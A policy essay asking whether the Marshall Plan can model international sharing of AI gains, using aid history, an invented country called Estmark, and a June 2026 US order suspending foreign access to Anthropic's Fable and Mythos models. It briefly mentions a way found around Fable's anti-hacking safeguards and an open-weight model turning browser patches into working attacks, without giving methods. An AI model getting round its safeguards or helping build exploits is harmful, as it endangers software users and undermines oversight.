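# Where the Marshall Plan analogy breaks down for sharing AI-generated abundance

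## The Marshall Plan and the case for using it as a model for AI

The Marshall Plan, officially the European Recovery Program, was an American programme of economic aid to Western Europe that ran from 1948 to 1952. The United States gave about $13 billion to 16 countries, mostly as grants, to help them restore production and trade after the Second World War. Many people consider it the most effective foreign aid programme the United States has ever run, and politicians have since called for new Marshall Plans for Eastern Europe, Iraq and the countries hit by Ebola.

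Some writers on artificial intelligence now also cite the Marshall Plan. They propose that a leader, meaning the state with the most capable AI systems together with the firms it hosts, would share the gains from AI with its partners. The partners would give something in return, for example help in keeping dangerous systems from spreading.

### From a speech to an aid programme

In 1947 Western Europe needed American food, fuel and machinery but had too few dollars to pay for them. Many countries had restarted their factories by running down stocks and selling foreign assets, which they could not keep doing for long. In a speech at Harvard University that June, George C. Marshall, the American secretary of state, said that American help should be "a cure rather than a mere palliative" (*Speech by US Secretary of State George C. Marshall, 'The Marshall Plan'*, 1947). He named no sum or list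 of goods. He said that Europe had to take the initiative, and that the United States would help draft the plan and support it. Sixteen countries met in Paris the next month to work out a joint request. The Soviet Union refused to take part and pressed its satellites to stay out.

The United States had already provided large-scale aid to Europe before 1948, but the Marshall Plan was designed differently. *The Marshall Plan* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) counts roughly $11 billion of American help between July 1945 and December 1947, two-thirds of it in loans and the rest in relief supplies, with little effect on recovery.

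Congress set out that design in the Economic Cooperation Act, the first part of the *Foreign Assistance Act of 1948*. Its stated purpose was to make the recipients "independent of extraordinary outside economic assistance" before the programme ended. Congress voted the money one year at a time and allowed no new aid after 30 June 1952, though goods already approved could be delivered for another twelve months. Paul Hoffman, the president of a car company, ran the programme as head of a new agency, the Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA).

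Each recipient had to sign an agreement with the United States promising to raise production, stabilize its currency, lower trade barriers, publish quarterly accounts of the aid and make scarce raw materials available to American buyers. Further aid depended on the recipients continuing to cooperate with one another.

Britain received the most, about $3.2 billion, followed by France with $2.7 billion, Italy with $1.5 billion and West Germany with $1.4 billion. Grants made up more than 90% of the aid. Historians' totals range from $10.3 billion to $13.6 billion because they disagree about which related programmes to count and when the plan ended.

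### How one shipment worked

The Marshall Foundation's *Examples of Marshall Plan Aid* lists Ford's British company, which received funds to replace worn machine tools so that it could build cars, trucks and tractors for export. Suppose the new tools cost $100,000, an invented figure, and the order followed the usual procedure.

The British government lists the tools among the imports for which it wants aid. The ECA checks the request against its priorities and approves it. Ford's British company then orders the tools from an American manufacturer much as it would in ordinary trade, because Congress had instructed the ECA to use private traders wherever it could. The manufacturer ships the tools and collects its $100,000 from an American bank at the ECA's expense, so the dollars never leave the United States.

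Ford's British company pays for the tools in pounds, and an equal sum goes into a special account in Britain, called a counterpart fund. Nobody converts the pounds into dollars. In *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*, the economic historian Albrecht Ritschl traces this rule to the interwar years, when Germany had great trouble turning money raised at home into foreign currency for its creditors.

The British government and the ECA then agree on a use for the pounds. Most recipients put a large part of their funds into things like power stations, railways and housing. Britain used its fund to reduce public debt, because spending the money would have pushed up prices. By the end of 1951, the funds had received the equivalent of $8.6 billion, of which about $4.8 billion was for investment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

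So a single grant gave Britain tools that it lacked the dollars to buy, and gave its government the equivalent in pounds to spend with American consent. The tools stayed in the factory and helped make goods that earned foreign currency.

Machine tools were more typical of later shipments than of the first ones. Food, animal feed, fertiliser and similar goods fell from about half of the aid in early 1948 to 27% a year later, while raw materials and machinery rose from 20% to about half. The Americans also sent experts. According to the Hoover Institution, these experts showed staff at a Dutch soap works how to cut processing time from five days to two hours with new machinery.

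Economists still argue about how much the Marshall Plan achieved. The aid hardly exceeded 2.5% of the recipients' national product, and Ritschl reports that researchers agree any effect came far more through the political conditions than through the amount. This supports using the plan as a model for bargaining, since it suggests that a modest transfer on the right terms can change what other governments do. But the model has to include those terms, because a large sum without them would have more in common with the aid of 1945 to 1947.

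### The argument for an AI version

Popular uses of the analogy tend to leave out the terms. *An AI Marshall Plan* (VandeHei and Allen, 2025), a column for the news site Axios, calls for an American-led alliance of Canada, Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and others against China. The allies would follow American rules for AI and help supply rare earth minerals, but the column has little on what they would receive. It applies the Marshall name mainly to a second proposal, a domestic programme for chips, energy, infrastructure and jobs. The Congressional Research Service found that people calling for a new Marshall Plan generally want the success or scale of the original and pass over the details.

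Proponents of strategic sharing predict that if AI keeps improving at its current pace, the companies that build it and the governments that host them will gain enormous wealth and technological power. Other states will want a share, and some may race to build their own frontier models (those among the most capable in existence). The leader can give them a reason not to by offering a trade. For example, the United States could give allied governments monitored access to advanced models that it keeps off the open market. In exchange, the allies would work at home to stop the spread of weaponized AI systems.

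Under the Marshall Plan, Europe got money and modern technology, and the United States got stronger alliances, markets for its goods and a more stable continent. Proponents of using the plan as a model hope that sharing AI could serve two similar purposes. It could bring states into a coalition that accepts common safety rules by compensating them for the cost of those rules. It could also protect the AI leader's head start, giving the leader time to slow down and test its systems before releasing them. For this second purpose, even rivals might receive defensive AI tools in return for a credible promise to stop certain high-risk work.

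The same proponents distinguish benefit sharing from power sharing. Benefit sharing, usually through money or monitored access, gives other states gains from AI without much changing the balance of power between giver and recipient. Power sharing changes that balance, and includes handing over a frontier model outright, supplying offensive military technology, or giving another state a veto over how the leader uses its AI. The proponents admit that the line is blurry, because a very large grant of money that the giver cannot take back also shifts power.

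The distinction matters because of what the leader may ask for. An ally might tighten its controls on chip exports in return for cheap access to a good model. A state that gives up its own advanced AI programme takes a much bigger risk, since the leader could accept the concession and later withhold the technology. Such a state would probably want some power in return, and it's far from obvious that the Marshall Plan offers a precedent.

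There is also a moral case for sharing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, on grounds that include human rights and the unfairness of where people happen to be born. Such a claim holds whether or not a recipient's government cooperates with the leader in return. The Marshall Plan was conditional aid to selected countries, so its record is relevant to the strategic case but has little bearing on the moral one.

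American policy so far leans towards selling AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, presented the American AI Export Program at a summit in India in 2026, according to the Atlantic Council. That June, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (Axios, 2026) reported that cheap and capable Chinese models were becoming hard for Washington to ignore as it tried to win customers abroad.

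### What a leader could share

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer sets these numbers through training, in which specialised chips process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. The chips and the data centres that house them are usually called "compute". Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, and so does running one for millions of users.

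Most customers never hold the model's weights. They have metered access, which means they send requests to the provider's machines and pay according to use. The provider can record or refuse requests, and can slow or end the service. Some developers publish their weights. Anyone may download these open-weight models, and the developer can't recall the copies afterwards.

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, divide the possibilities into three forms:

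- sharing resources for AI development, such as compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods;
- sharing access to finished systems, through applications, through connections to a provider's model or through open models;
- sharing financial proceeds, for example a portion of AI companies' profits or of the tax revenue they generate.

They use "benefit sharing" more broadly than the strategic proponents do, since gifts of compute or open models can clearly change a recipient's power. Comparing their category of access with the Marshall Plan also requires splitting it, because recipients are in very different positions depending on whether they get a metered service, which the provider can end at any time, or a published model, which the provider can never take back.

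Calls for sharing also differ in their motives. Dennis and colleagues find three: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical interests of the leading states. These can conflict. A powerful state could use sharing to push a weaker one into policies that harm the weaker state's interests. Someone who cares about self-determination will see that as a danger, while a strategist in the powerful state's government may see it as the reason to share.

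### An invented ally with three offers

Estmark is an invented country with 20 million people, a car industry, good hospitals and a defence treaty with the leader. It has no frontier model and only small data centres. The leader wants Estmark to drop its plan to train a frontier model and to stop local firms from reselling advanced chips to the leader's main rival. In return, the leader is willing to make one of three offers.

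(a) The leader taxes its AI companies to give Estmark $2 billion a year for four years. Estmark may spend the money as it likes.

(b) Under metered access, Estmark's ministries, hospitals and firms can use the leader's best model for free, up to a yearly limit. The model stays on machines in the leader's territory, and the leader's companies monitor its use.

(c) Model weights with compute: a copy of the same model and enough chips to run it in a data centre in Estmark, under the control of Estmark's own staff.

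Offer (a) is the closest to the Marshall Plan on paper. But Ford's British company wanted dollars to buy machine tools, which American manufacturers were free to sell. Estmark can use its money to buy advanced chips or a frontier model only if the leader lets its companies sell them. Offer (b), which proponents of strategic sharing put forward most readily, counts as benefit sharing, while offer (c) is power sharing.

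Six features of the Marshall Plan bear on whether it can serve as a model for any of these offers:

1. What is left behind. The machine tools went on working in the British factory after the aid had ended.
2. Revocability. The United States could cancel a shipment that had not yet gone out. Getting back tools already bolted to a factory floor was another matter.
3. Danger. Soap machinery and fertiliser are poor weapons, whereas wider access to advanced AI could put dangerous capabilities into more hands.
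4. Shared fear. Washington and many Western European governments were afraid of communism. Estmark may be less worried about the leader's rival than about depending on the leader.
5. The power gap. The United States was far richer than the countries it helped, but it could not expect to become so strong that their cooperation no longer mattered. Some people expect advanced AI to put a leader in that position.
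6. The giver's interest. American officials believed that a poor and unstable Europe would harm the United States, and they persuaded Congress to pay for its recovery. A leader in AI would need a comparable reason to keep paying for Estmark.

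## What recipients could do without the giver

The Marshall Plan ended on schedule and left its recipients producing more on their own. A partner that relies on shared AI may be left with very little once the sharing ends, which is the biggest weakness of the analogy.

The useful measure is independent capacity, meaning what a recipient can still produce, run and repair if the giver stops helping. Western Europe had more of this capacity in 1952 than in 1948. Whether sharing AI would also increase it depends on which parts of an AI system the recipient holds and how quickly they go out of date.

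### Western Europe after the aid

By the end of 1951, Western European industry was producing 55% more than in 1947 and 41% more than in 1938, according to the Marshall Foundation's *Analyzing the Marshall Plan* (2014), which implies that output in 1947 was about 9% below the pre-war level. West Germany had much more to recover. Its output in 1948 was little more than half its 1938 level, according to a German statistical table, *Index der industriellen Produktion*.

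| Industrial output (1938 = 100) | 1938 | Near the start of the plan | 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 100 | about 91 (1947) | 141 (end of year) |
| West Germany | 100 | 52 (1948) | 111 |

Western Europe's economy kept growing after the programme closed, by 4.8% a year for two decades from 1953. American aid did not end as completely as the law suggests, because it shifted towards rearmament after the Korean War broke out. But European factories no longer needed grants to buy machines and raw materials.

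### The productivity programme

The Americans left behind more than machinery. In May 1948 James Silberman and Kenneth Van Auken of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics went to England and then France to investigate industrial production. Silberman visited 35 English factories and found that the main problem was how managers organised production. He found much the same in 16 French factories. Europeans tended to blame the war, but he pointed out that Europe had already fallen far behind the United States in output per person before it (Wasser and Dolfman 2005, *BLS and the Marshall Plan*).

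Some officials in Washington had wanted to continue with charity and loans. Others, backed by big business, expected that teaching Europeans American production methods would solve the problem for good. This teaching became the part of the Marshall Plan called technical assistance. Hoffman, the head of the ECA, and the British minister Sir Stafford Cripps set up an Anglo-American Council on Productivity. The Bureau wrote reports for European readers on individual American plants, giving the hours of labour each department and important operation needed to make a product. European managers also visited such plants.

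In *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019), the economist Michela Giorcelli tested whether this kind of teaching had lasting effects. She studied the programme's Italian branch, which ran from 1952 to 1958, mostly after the Marshall Plan had formally ended. Small and medium-sized manufacturers in five regions could apply to send managers to the United States, buy advanced American machines with subsidised loans, or do both. The managers attended formal training and seminars and visited American firms, according to UCLA Economics' *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfer*.

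In 1952, after the firms had applied, the United States unexpectedly cut the budget, so only firms in five provinces, one in each region, took part. Giorcelli could therefore compare them with firms that had applied for the same help but were excluded because of their province. The two groups had looked very similar before the cut. She collected balance sheets for all 6,065 eligible firms, from five years before the programme to 15 years after it.

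Training had large effects. Her summary for Microeconomic Insights, *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*, reports that 90% of the firms that sent managers were still in business after 15 years, against 68% of the comparison firms. Productivity at the firms that sent managers rose by 15% within a year and by 49.3% over 15 years, and was still rising at the end of that period. Firms that received only machines improved gradually for about ten years, then leveled off. Firms that received both training and machines improved by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

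The managers brought home fairly ordinary practices, such as maintaining machines regularly, keeping track of orders and training staff. More than 90% of the firms adopted them within three years and still used them 15 years later, without continued support from America. But the practices hardly spread to other firms. One likely reason is that managers seldom changed jobs. Of those who made the trip, 88% were with the same firm 15 years later.

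The much larger sums that Italy spent on public works also had effects that outlasted the aid. Historians who compare whole countries disagree about how much Marshall aid contributed to recovery, and some hold that recovery was well under way before 1948. *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2023) instead compares 91 provinces within Italy, using records of 14,912 reconstruction projects.

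Simply comparing provinces that received more money with those that received less could mislead, because officials may have steered money towards provinces with better or worse prospects. Bianchi and Giorcelli addressed this by using the Allied bombing of 1944 and 1945, which hit roads, railways and German positions according to where the armies were fighting. The provinces bombed most heavily had much the same pre-war economies as the rest but later received more reconstruction money, so the bombing assigned grants somewhat randomly.

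An extra $29 million in grants (in 2010 dollars), a typical difference between provinces, raised the number of industrial firms by 29% and industrial employment by 62%, relative to pre-war levels. The method assumes that the bombing affected later growth only through the grants. The timing supports this, because provinces with larger grants pulled ahead only after the first new roads and railways opened, not right after the war. Their advantage peaked in the 1971 census, almost 20 years after the aid ended, and then shrank.

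### Restoring capacity and creating it

Both Italian studies concern a country that already had an industrial economy. Bianchi and Giorcelli note that between 80% and 90% of Italy's industrial capacity survived the war, but 70% of the roads were damaged and 45% of the railway system was out of use. Factories struggled to get materials in and products out. Once the grants had paid for roads and railways, the factories could make and ship goods on their own.

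Much the same was true of Western Europe as a whole. It had engineers, companies, banks and working governments, and it had produced more in 1938 than it did in 1947. Marshall aid mainly restored capacity that Europe had built before. The productivity programme also taught methods that many firms had never used, but those firms already had factories in which to try them. Even then, the machines on their own mostly helped firms that were already more productive, and the firms that never applied were on average smaller and less productive than those that did.

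Most of an AI leader's potential partners have never built a frontier model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. If the aim is for Estmark to eventually produce such models by itself, aid would have to create that ability from a much lower starting point than postwar Europe's, and the Marshall Plan's success is weak evidence that four years would be enough.

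A more modest aim is for Estmark to keep running good AI after the aid ends, whoever trained it. That depends on chips, data centres, staff, model weights and updates.

### What each part needs from the leader

Chips are the hardest part to replace. In October 2025, American firms controlled nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, while China had 15% and Europe 5%, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. Under offer (c), Estmark would own its chips but need the leader's permission to replace them. If the leader refused, the existing chips would keep working, but the stock would gradually shrink as chips failed and fall behind as other countries installed faster ones.

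A modest data centre can run better models each year on its old chips, although it won't catch up with the leader, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match a frontier model's performance within a year or less.

The data centre's building, power supply and cooling can outlast several sets of chips, and Estmark's own companies could build and repair most of these parts. Who owns the servers matters more than where they are. Liu (2026) points out in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, written for the Bennett School in Cambridge, that if an American cloud company owns the servers, American authorities can demand the data on them under the Cloud Act, even when the machines are abroad. The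 owner could also switch the servers off.

Skilled staff depend least on the leader once they have learned the work. According to the essay on the OECD's site, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That overstates the expertise available in those countries, because a researcher who grew up in Estmark and works in California can't repair anything in Estmark's hospitals. Running a large model for a whole country also takes many engineers who never publish a paper. Their knowledge needs updating, but it stays useful much longer than any one model. The greater risk is that they leave, since AI engineers are unlikely to stay as the Italian managers Giorcelli studied did.

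Weights are different because a copy of the file never wears out. Estmark's copy under offer (c) would work for as long as there were chips to run it, but its ranking against newer models would fall. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. As of July 2026, no later model had led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

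A partner cut off from the developer would first miss the developer's updates, which improve the model, correct faults and block newly discovered ways of tricking it. Customers with metered access get these updates automatically. Under offer (c), Estmark's engineers could adjust their own copy, but they could not produce the next version without the training effort that Estmark has agreed to give up.

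The ordinary software around the model also needs security fixes, and going without them is becoming more dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. A system that never gets fixes stays open to such attacks.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

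A partner that loses access to the leader's model can download an open-weight one. Epoch AI found that, from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap in score was 8 points, similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The four-month figure uses a lenient standard, which counts an open model as caught up once its score is not clearly worse than the older leader's. Requiring a higher score raises the estimate to six months. Both figures may understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

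A partner whose model lagged by eight months or so would still be far from helpless. Estmark's hospitals could still summarise patient records, and its car makers could still write software, with a model that would have been among the world's best less than a year earlier. The lag would hurt most where Estmark competes with somebody who has the newest model, as when it defends its networks against attack.

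This fallback depends on someone continuing to publish strong models, which no treaty obliges anyone to do. Many of the best published models in Epoch AI's data also come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. If China is the leader's main rival, Estmark would be replacing its ally's model with one from the country the alliance is meant to counter.

### Estmark after four years

Suppose the leader keeps its word and the aid runs for four years, with an end date everyone has known from the start. The Marshall Plan also had a fixed end date, and according to the Marshall Foundation's history, this deadline made European self-help a believable requirement.

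Under offer (a), Estmark has received $8 billion, or $400 for each inhabitant. What remains depends on how it spent the money. Power stations, data centre buildings and university courses would remain useful, much as Italy's railways did. Subscriptions to the leader's model would leave Estmark with no more than offer (b) does. The money would also cover training a large model, but Estmark has promised not to train a frontier model. The OECD site's essay puts the cost of training a large model at hundreds of millions of dollars today and perhaps several billion within a few years.

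When offer (b) ends, the accounts close. Estmark keeps the software its people wrote with the model's help, the records its ministries put in order, and a workforce used to working with AI. It can move to an open-weight model, but it began with only small data centres and the offer gave it no reason to build larger ones. Renting foreign machines would get it running again quickly but create a new dependence. Estmark would be in a much better position if it had spent those four years preparing for the end, so a lot depends on whether its government believed the accounts would close on the stated date.

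Under offer (c), everything in the data centre still works on the day after the aid ends, but the model is out of date. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since September 2024. If that pace held for four more years and Estmark received no new versions, its copy would end up 56 points behind, or seven times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That projection is a guess, and points on an index don't translate neatly into usefulness. In its fifth year, a model will still draft hospital letters as well as it did in its first.

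Estmark would probably have stopped using the donated weights long before then. If open-weight models trail by four to eight months, a free download would match the leader's model within a year of its release, and Estmark could run it on the chips it had received. The weights are the most sensitive part of the offer, because others might steal or misuse them, but they would also lose their special value soonest. They are more like animal feed, which was badly needed on arrival and gone by the following year, while the chips and the staff who know how to run them are much closer to the machine tools of 1948.

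All three offers also require Estmark to promise not to build a frontier model. The Marshall Plan imposed no such restriction on Britain or France, and it required recipients to promise to raise production. After four years, the team that would have trained Estmark's model has found other work, perhaps abroad, and a government that wanted to restart the project would be further behind than if it had refused the deal. Estmark may have given up little, since it may never have had much chance of success. But the recovery of European industry is not a precedent for a sharing scheme that rewards partners for leaving a capacity unbuilt.

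### Spare parts, oil and learning by use

One reply is that Marshall goods needed continuing supplies too. A tractor is useless without fuel, and an American machine tool eventually needs replacement parts. Europe was not self-sufficient in 1952, and Congress had not required it to be. The legal aim was to free Europe from "extraordinary" assistance, meaning that it should be able to pay its own way.

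By that standard the plan did well. Exports from the recipient countries were over 90% higher in 1950 than in 1947, the Marshall Foundation reports, and Europe's dollar deficit fell from $8.5 billion to $1 billion by the end of 1950. A British factory that wanted an American part could increasingly buy it with dollars Europe had earned.

The reply seriously weakens the simple version of the contrast. If Estmark's car makers earn more because they use AI, they may be able to pay the full price when the free access ends, and Estmark would then be independent in the sense Congress meant. The number of sellers still differs, however. A factory that could not get a part from its American supplier could try another firm or have a local workshop make it. Frontier models come from a few companies in one country, whose government can forbid the sale. If it did, being able to pay would not be enough,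 and Estmark's independence would depend on the next-best model it could get elsewhere.

A more hopeful reply is that using AI builds skills and companies that outlast the aid. Giorcelli's results give this some support, since the most durable gains in Italy came from what managers had learned, not from the machines. A hospital that has spent four years learning which tasks a model does well, how to check the model's answers and how to organize its own records can use most of that knowledge with any other model. New firms that sell AI tools to car makers could also switch suppliers, unless they had built everything around one company's service.

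The Italian case also shows the limits of this reply. The managers learned how to run a factory by visiting factories, then went home and ran their own. Using a model over a network teaches people how to use a model, but gives them little practice in running a data centre and almost none in training a model. Metered access might therefore produce a strong set of companies that use AI but all depend on a part that Estmark cannot supply. Nobody has yet followed users of a shared AI service for 15 years, so the size of any lasting benefit is unknown.

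### Could the partners supply themselves?

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls it "structurally infeasible" for almost any country to avoid dependence by building its own AI from the chips up. The report, from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, describes AI as a stack of layers, from minerals and energy through chips and data to applications, in which a few suppliers control critical points. Even the European Union, whose members are together strong in almost every layer, falls short in computing hardware.

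Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence" instead. A government would list what it depends on in each layer, spread its purchases among several suppliers and insist on technical standards that make switching easy. American technology companies are among the donors to both institutions and would gain from such advice, though the report says that donations did not influence its findings. The advice would still help Estmark. If its hospitals had used software that works with several models, the end of offer (b) would disrupt them much less.

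Liu agrees that total self-reliance is an illusion, but thinks that middle powers have more bargaining strength than they realise. Advanced chips, for example, require lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Countries that each control something essential could band together, so that cutting them off would do too much harm to whoever tried it. Liu also notes that South Korea fostered its own producers of chip-making chemicals after Japan restricted exports of them to South Korea in 2019. She offers this as a warning about using trade as a weapon, but it is also an example of a country replacing a lost supply. South Korea, however, had a large chip industry to build on, which Estmark lacks.

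The essay on the OECD's site is more optimistic. It compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Mid-sized economies could share the cost of training a model, and each could then run it at home. The essay cites Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as proof that European countries can carry out joint projects like this. It also points to growing computing resources, including Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 AI chips, and five planned European centres, with over 100,000 each by 2027.

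Tanner and colleagues doubt that a country can own every layer, while the essay claims only that a group of countries could train a competitive model. Both could be right, because a group could train its own model on chips bought from abroad. Jupiter runs on chips from the American company Nvidia. Training a model together would still give the countries one that no supplier could switch off, and a staff able to produce the next version for as long as the chips lasted.

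It is much less certain that such a project could reach the frontier. Europe has only 5% of the world's computing power, and the essay's examples of AI cooperation are research partnerships, one of which includes American laboratories. A joint project would also need members, but each partner that accepts the leader's bargain promises not to train frontier models. The deal that gives Estmark cheap access for four years therefore makes it harder for anyone to build the alternative Estmark would want when those years end.

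## Stopping the aid and switching off the service

So far Estmark's leader has kept its word, and the aid has ended on the agreed date. A giver can also stop early, either because it has fallen out with the recipient or for unrelated reasons. The United States suspended part of its Marshall aid in December 1948, and in June 2026 it cut off foreign access to two AI models. The 1948 suspension held up future shipments but left everything already delivered in working order, whereas the 2026 order took only hours to disable a service that people were using.

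### The Dutch war in Indonesia

The Netherlands received Marshall aid for itself and a separate allocation for its colony, the Dutch East Indies. Nationalists led by Sukarno and Mohammad Hatta had declared the colony independent in 1945 as the Republic of Indonesia. The Dutch government feared economic ruin if it left the colony. One estimate from 1945 put the colony's direct and indirect contribution at almost 14% of Dutch national income before the war. On 18 December 1948 Dutch forces attacked the Republic for the second time, captured its leaders and occupied much of its territory.

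An American intelligence report from the following month, *Consequences of Dutch "Police Action" in Indonesia* (1949), warned that the attack had given the Soviet Union a powerful propaganda weapon and might turn a bloc of Asian countries against the United States. Washington had already acted. *Makin to Department of External Affairs and Australian Delegation, United Nations* (1948), a cable sent from Washington on 20 December, reported that the State Department was urgently considering suspending aid to the Indies, "as distinct from the Netherlands".

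Two days later Hoffman, the head of the ECA, stopped authorising purchases of supplies for Indonesia and barred new contracts under authorisations already issued. He said the situation was too unclear to tell whether the aid would reach the Indonesian people or help recovery. The programme for the Netherlands itself continued. The Australian cable *Embassy in Washington to Department of External Affairs* (1948) reported that, as far as the diplomats could learn, shipments already on their way and contracts already signed would also go ahead.

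The suspension affected very little. The Dutch Australian Cultural Centre's *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of Indonesia, 1947–49* summarises work by the historian Pierre van der Eng, who found that the ECA had already authorised $61 million of the $64 million meant for Indonesia, and that deliveries continued. Critchley, an Australian diplomat in Batavia (now Jakarta), had reached much the same view within a day. In *Critchley to Department of External Affairs* (1948), he wrote that stopping aid to Indonesia alone was "little more than a gesture" and that only a threat to aid for the Netherlands was likely to work.

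That threat came mainly from Congress. On 31 March 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, that Americans thought the Netherlands guilty of aggression and that this put its Marshall aid in serious danger. Support was growing in Congress for the Brewster Amendment, a measure against that aid. The administration opposed the amendment, but Acheson used the support for it to press for a settlement. He said that without one, Congress would certainly not pay for military supplies to the Netherlands.

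Stikker answered that his government might then reconsider signing the North Atlantic Treaty. The Dutch ambassador said his country could understand conditions if they were reasonable and applied to every recipient. Acheson replied that the problem was one of "hard political facts", not principle, according to the Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949). So the Dutch faced a penalty nobody had set out in advance, and they could bargain over it only because Washington wanted them in the alliance.

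The Netherlands returned to negotiations and transferred sovereignty to Indonesia in December 1949. Many writers have concluded that the threat of losing Marshall aid forced the Dutch to leave. Van der Eng disagrees, because neither the prospect of aid in 1947 nor the apparent threat to it in 1948 had stopped them from attacking. He treats the aid as one pressure among several. The United Nations was demanding the return of the Republican government, and an influential Dutch official, Hans Hirschfeld, had argued that Dutch companies could keep their property and profits without political control of the country. The United States also repeatedly refused to end aid to the Netherlands, partly because it did not want to weaken a future ally.

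If van der Eng is right, Marshall aid was a fairly weak means of pressure. It worked slowly, and the United States was reluctant to withhold the part whose loss would have hurt the recipient.

### What keeps working after a cut-off

If Congress had ended all aid to the Netherlands in the spring of 1949, Dutch factories would have missed the next cargoes of cotton or metal, and some would have run short of materials over the following weeks or months. Their machines would still have worked unless the Americans had sent somebody to take them away.

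With metered access, the recipient never receives the model itself. An Estmark hospital has its own records and software, but any part of the software that relies on the leader's model fails as soon as the model stops responding. This happens whether the hospital has used the model for a week or for three years.

| If the giver stops halfway | What the recipient loses | What works the next morning |
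|---|---|---|
| Marshall aid | Cargoes not yet sent | Machines, railways and stocks of goods |
| Offer (a), money | The remaining payments | Whatever Estmark has bought outright |
| Offer (b), metered access | The model, for every user | Records and software that don't need the model |
| Offer (c), weights and chips | New versions and replacement chips | The model and the data centre |

Offers (a) and (c) are close to the Marshall Plan in that the leader can end the flow, and Estmark then has some time to adjust while it lives off what it has. Offer (b) gives Estmark almost no time to adjust. Offer (b) appeals to proponents of strategic sharing partly because the leader can take it back.

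### The shutdown of June 2026

The American company Anthropic released two versions of a new AI model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon in Washington, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everybody. Willison (2026), a software developer running a script to detect when Fable stopped answering, lost access at 9:59 that evening, less than five hours after the order arrived.

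Officials had learned of a way to get round the safeguards that stop people from using Fable for hacking. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much this mattered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that the technique was narrow and that models already on the market could do the same things without it. The company wrote that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

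The government's side is harder to reconstruct because the government did not publish the order. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, later wrote on social media that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovCon Wire. In a letter to the company, he said he was lifting the ban because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, according to a Financial Times report repeated in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On this account, the order worked because it produced better safeguards. Anthropic did strengthen them but maintained that the original flaw had exposed nothing dangerous. The company had an interest in saying so, and outsiders have not seen the government's evidence.

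The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the most likely basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The act lets the Commerce Department inform a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity, on the grounds that it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. They usually concern particular customers, and Just Security found no precedent for one that covered every foreigner. Some export specialists doubted that the law applied at all, because a customer abroad uses the model remotely and nobody ships it anywhere.

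The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable came back for users worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign organisations in the same programme were still waiting when the controls ended. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says only that the company was still coordinating their return with the government.

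### Who lost access and how they responded

The order made no exception for allies. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had just negotiated access to Mythos and lost it within days. NATO also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Many of these organisations wanted to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, so the order stopped defensive work in friendly countries. More than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter against the order.

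On 14 June a European Commission spokesperson said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission then held talks with the White House. Anthropic was willing to serve European customers, but it had no power to decide whether they regained access to the model.

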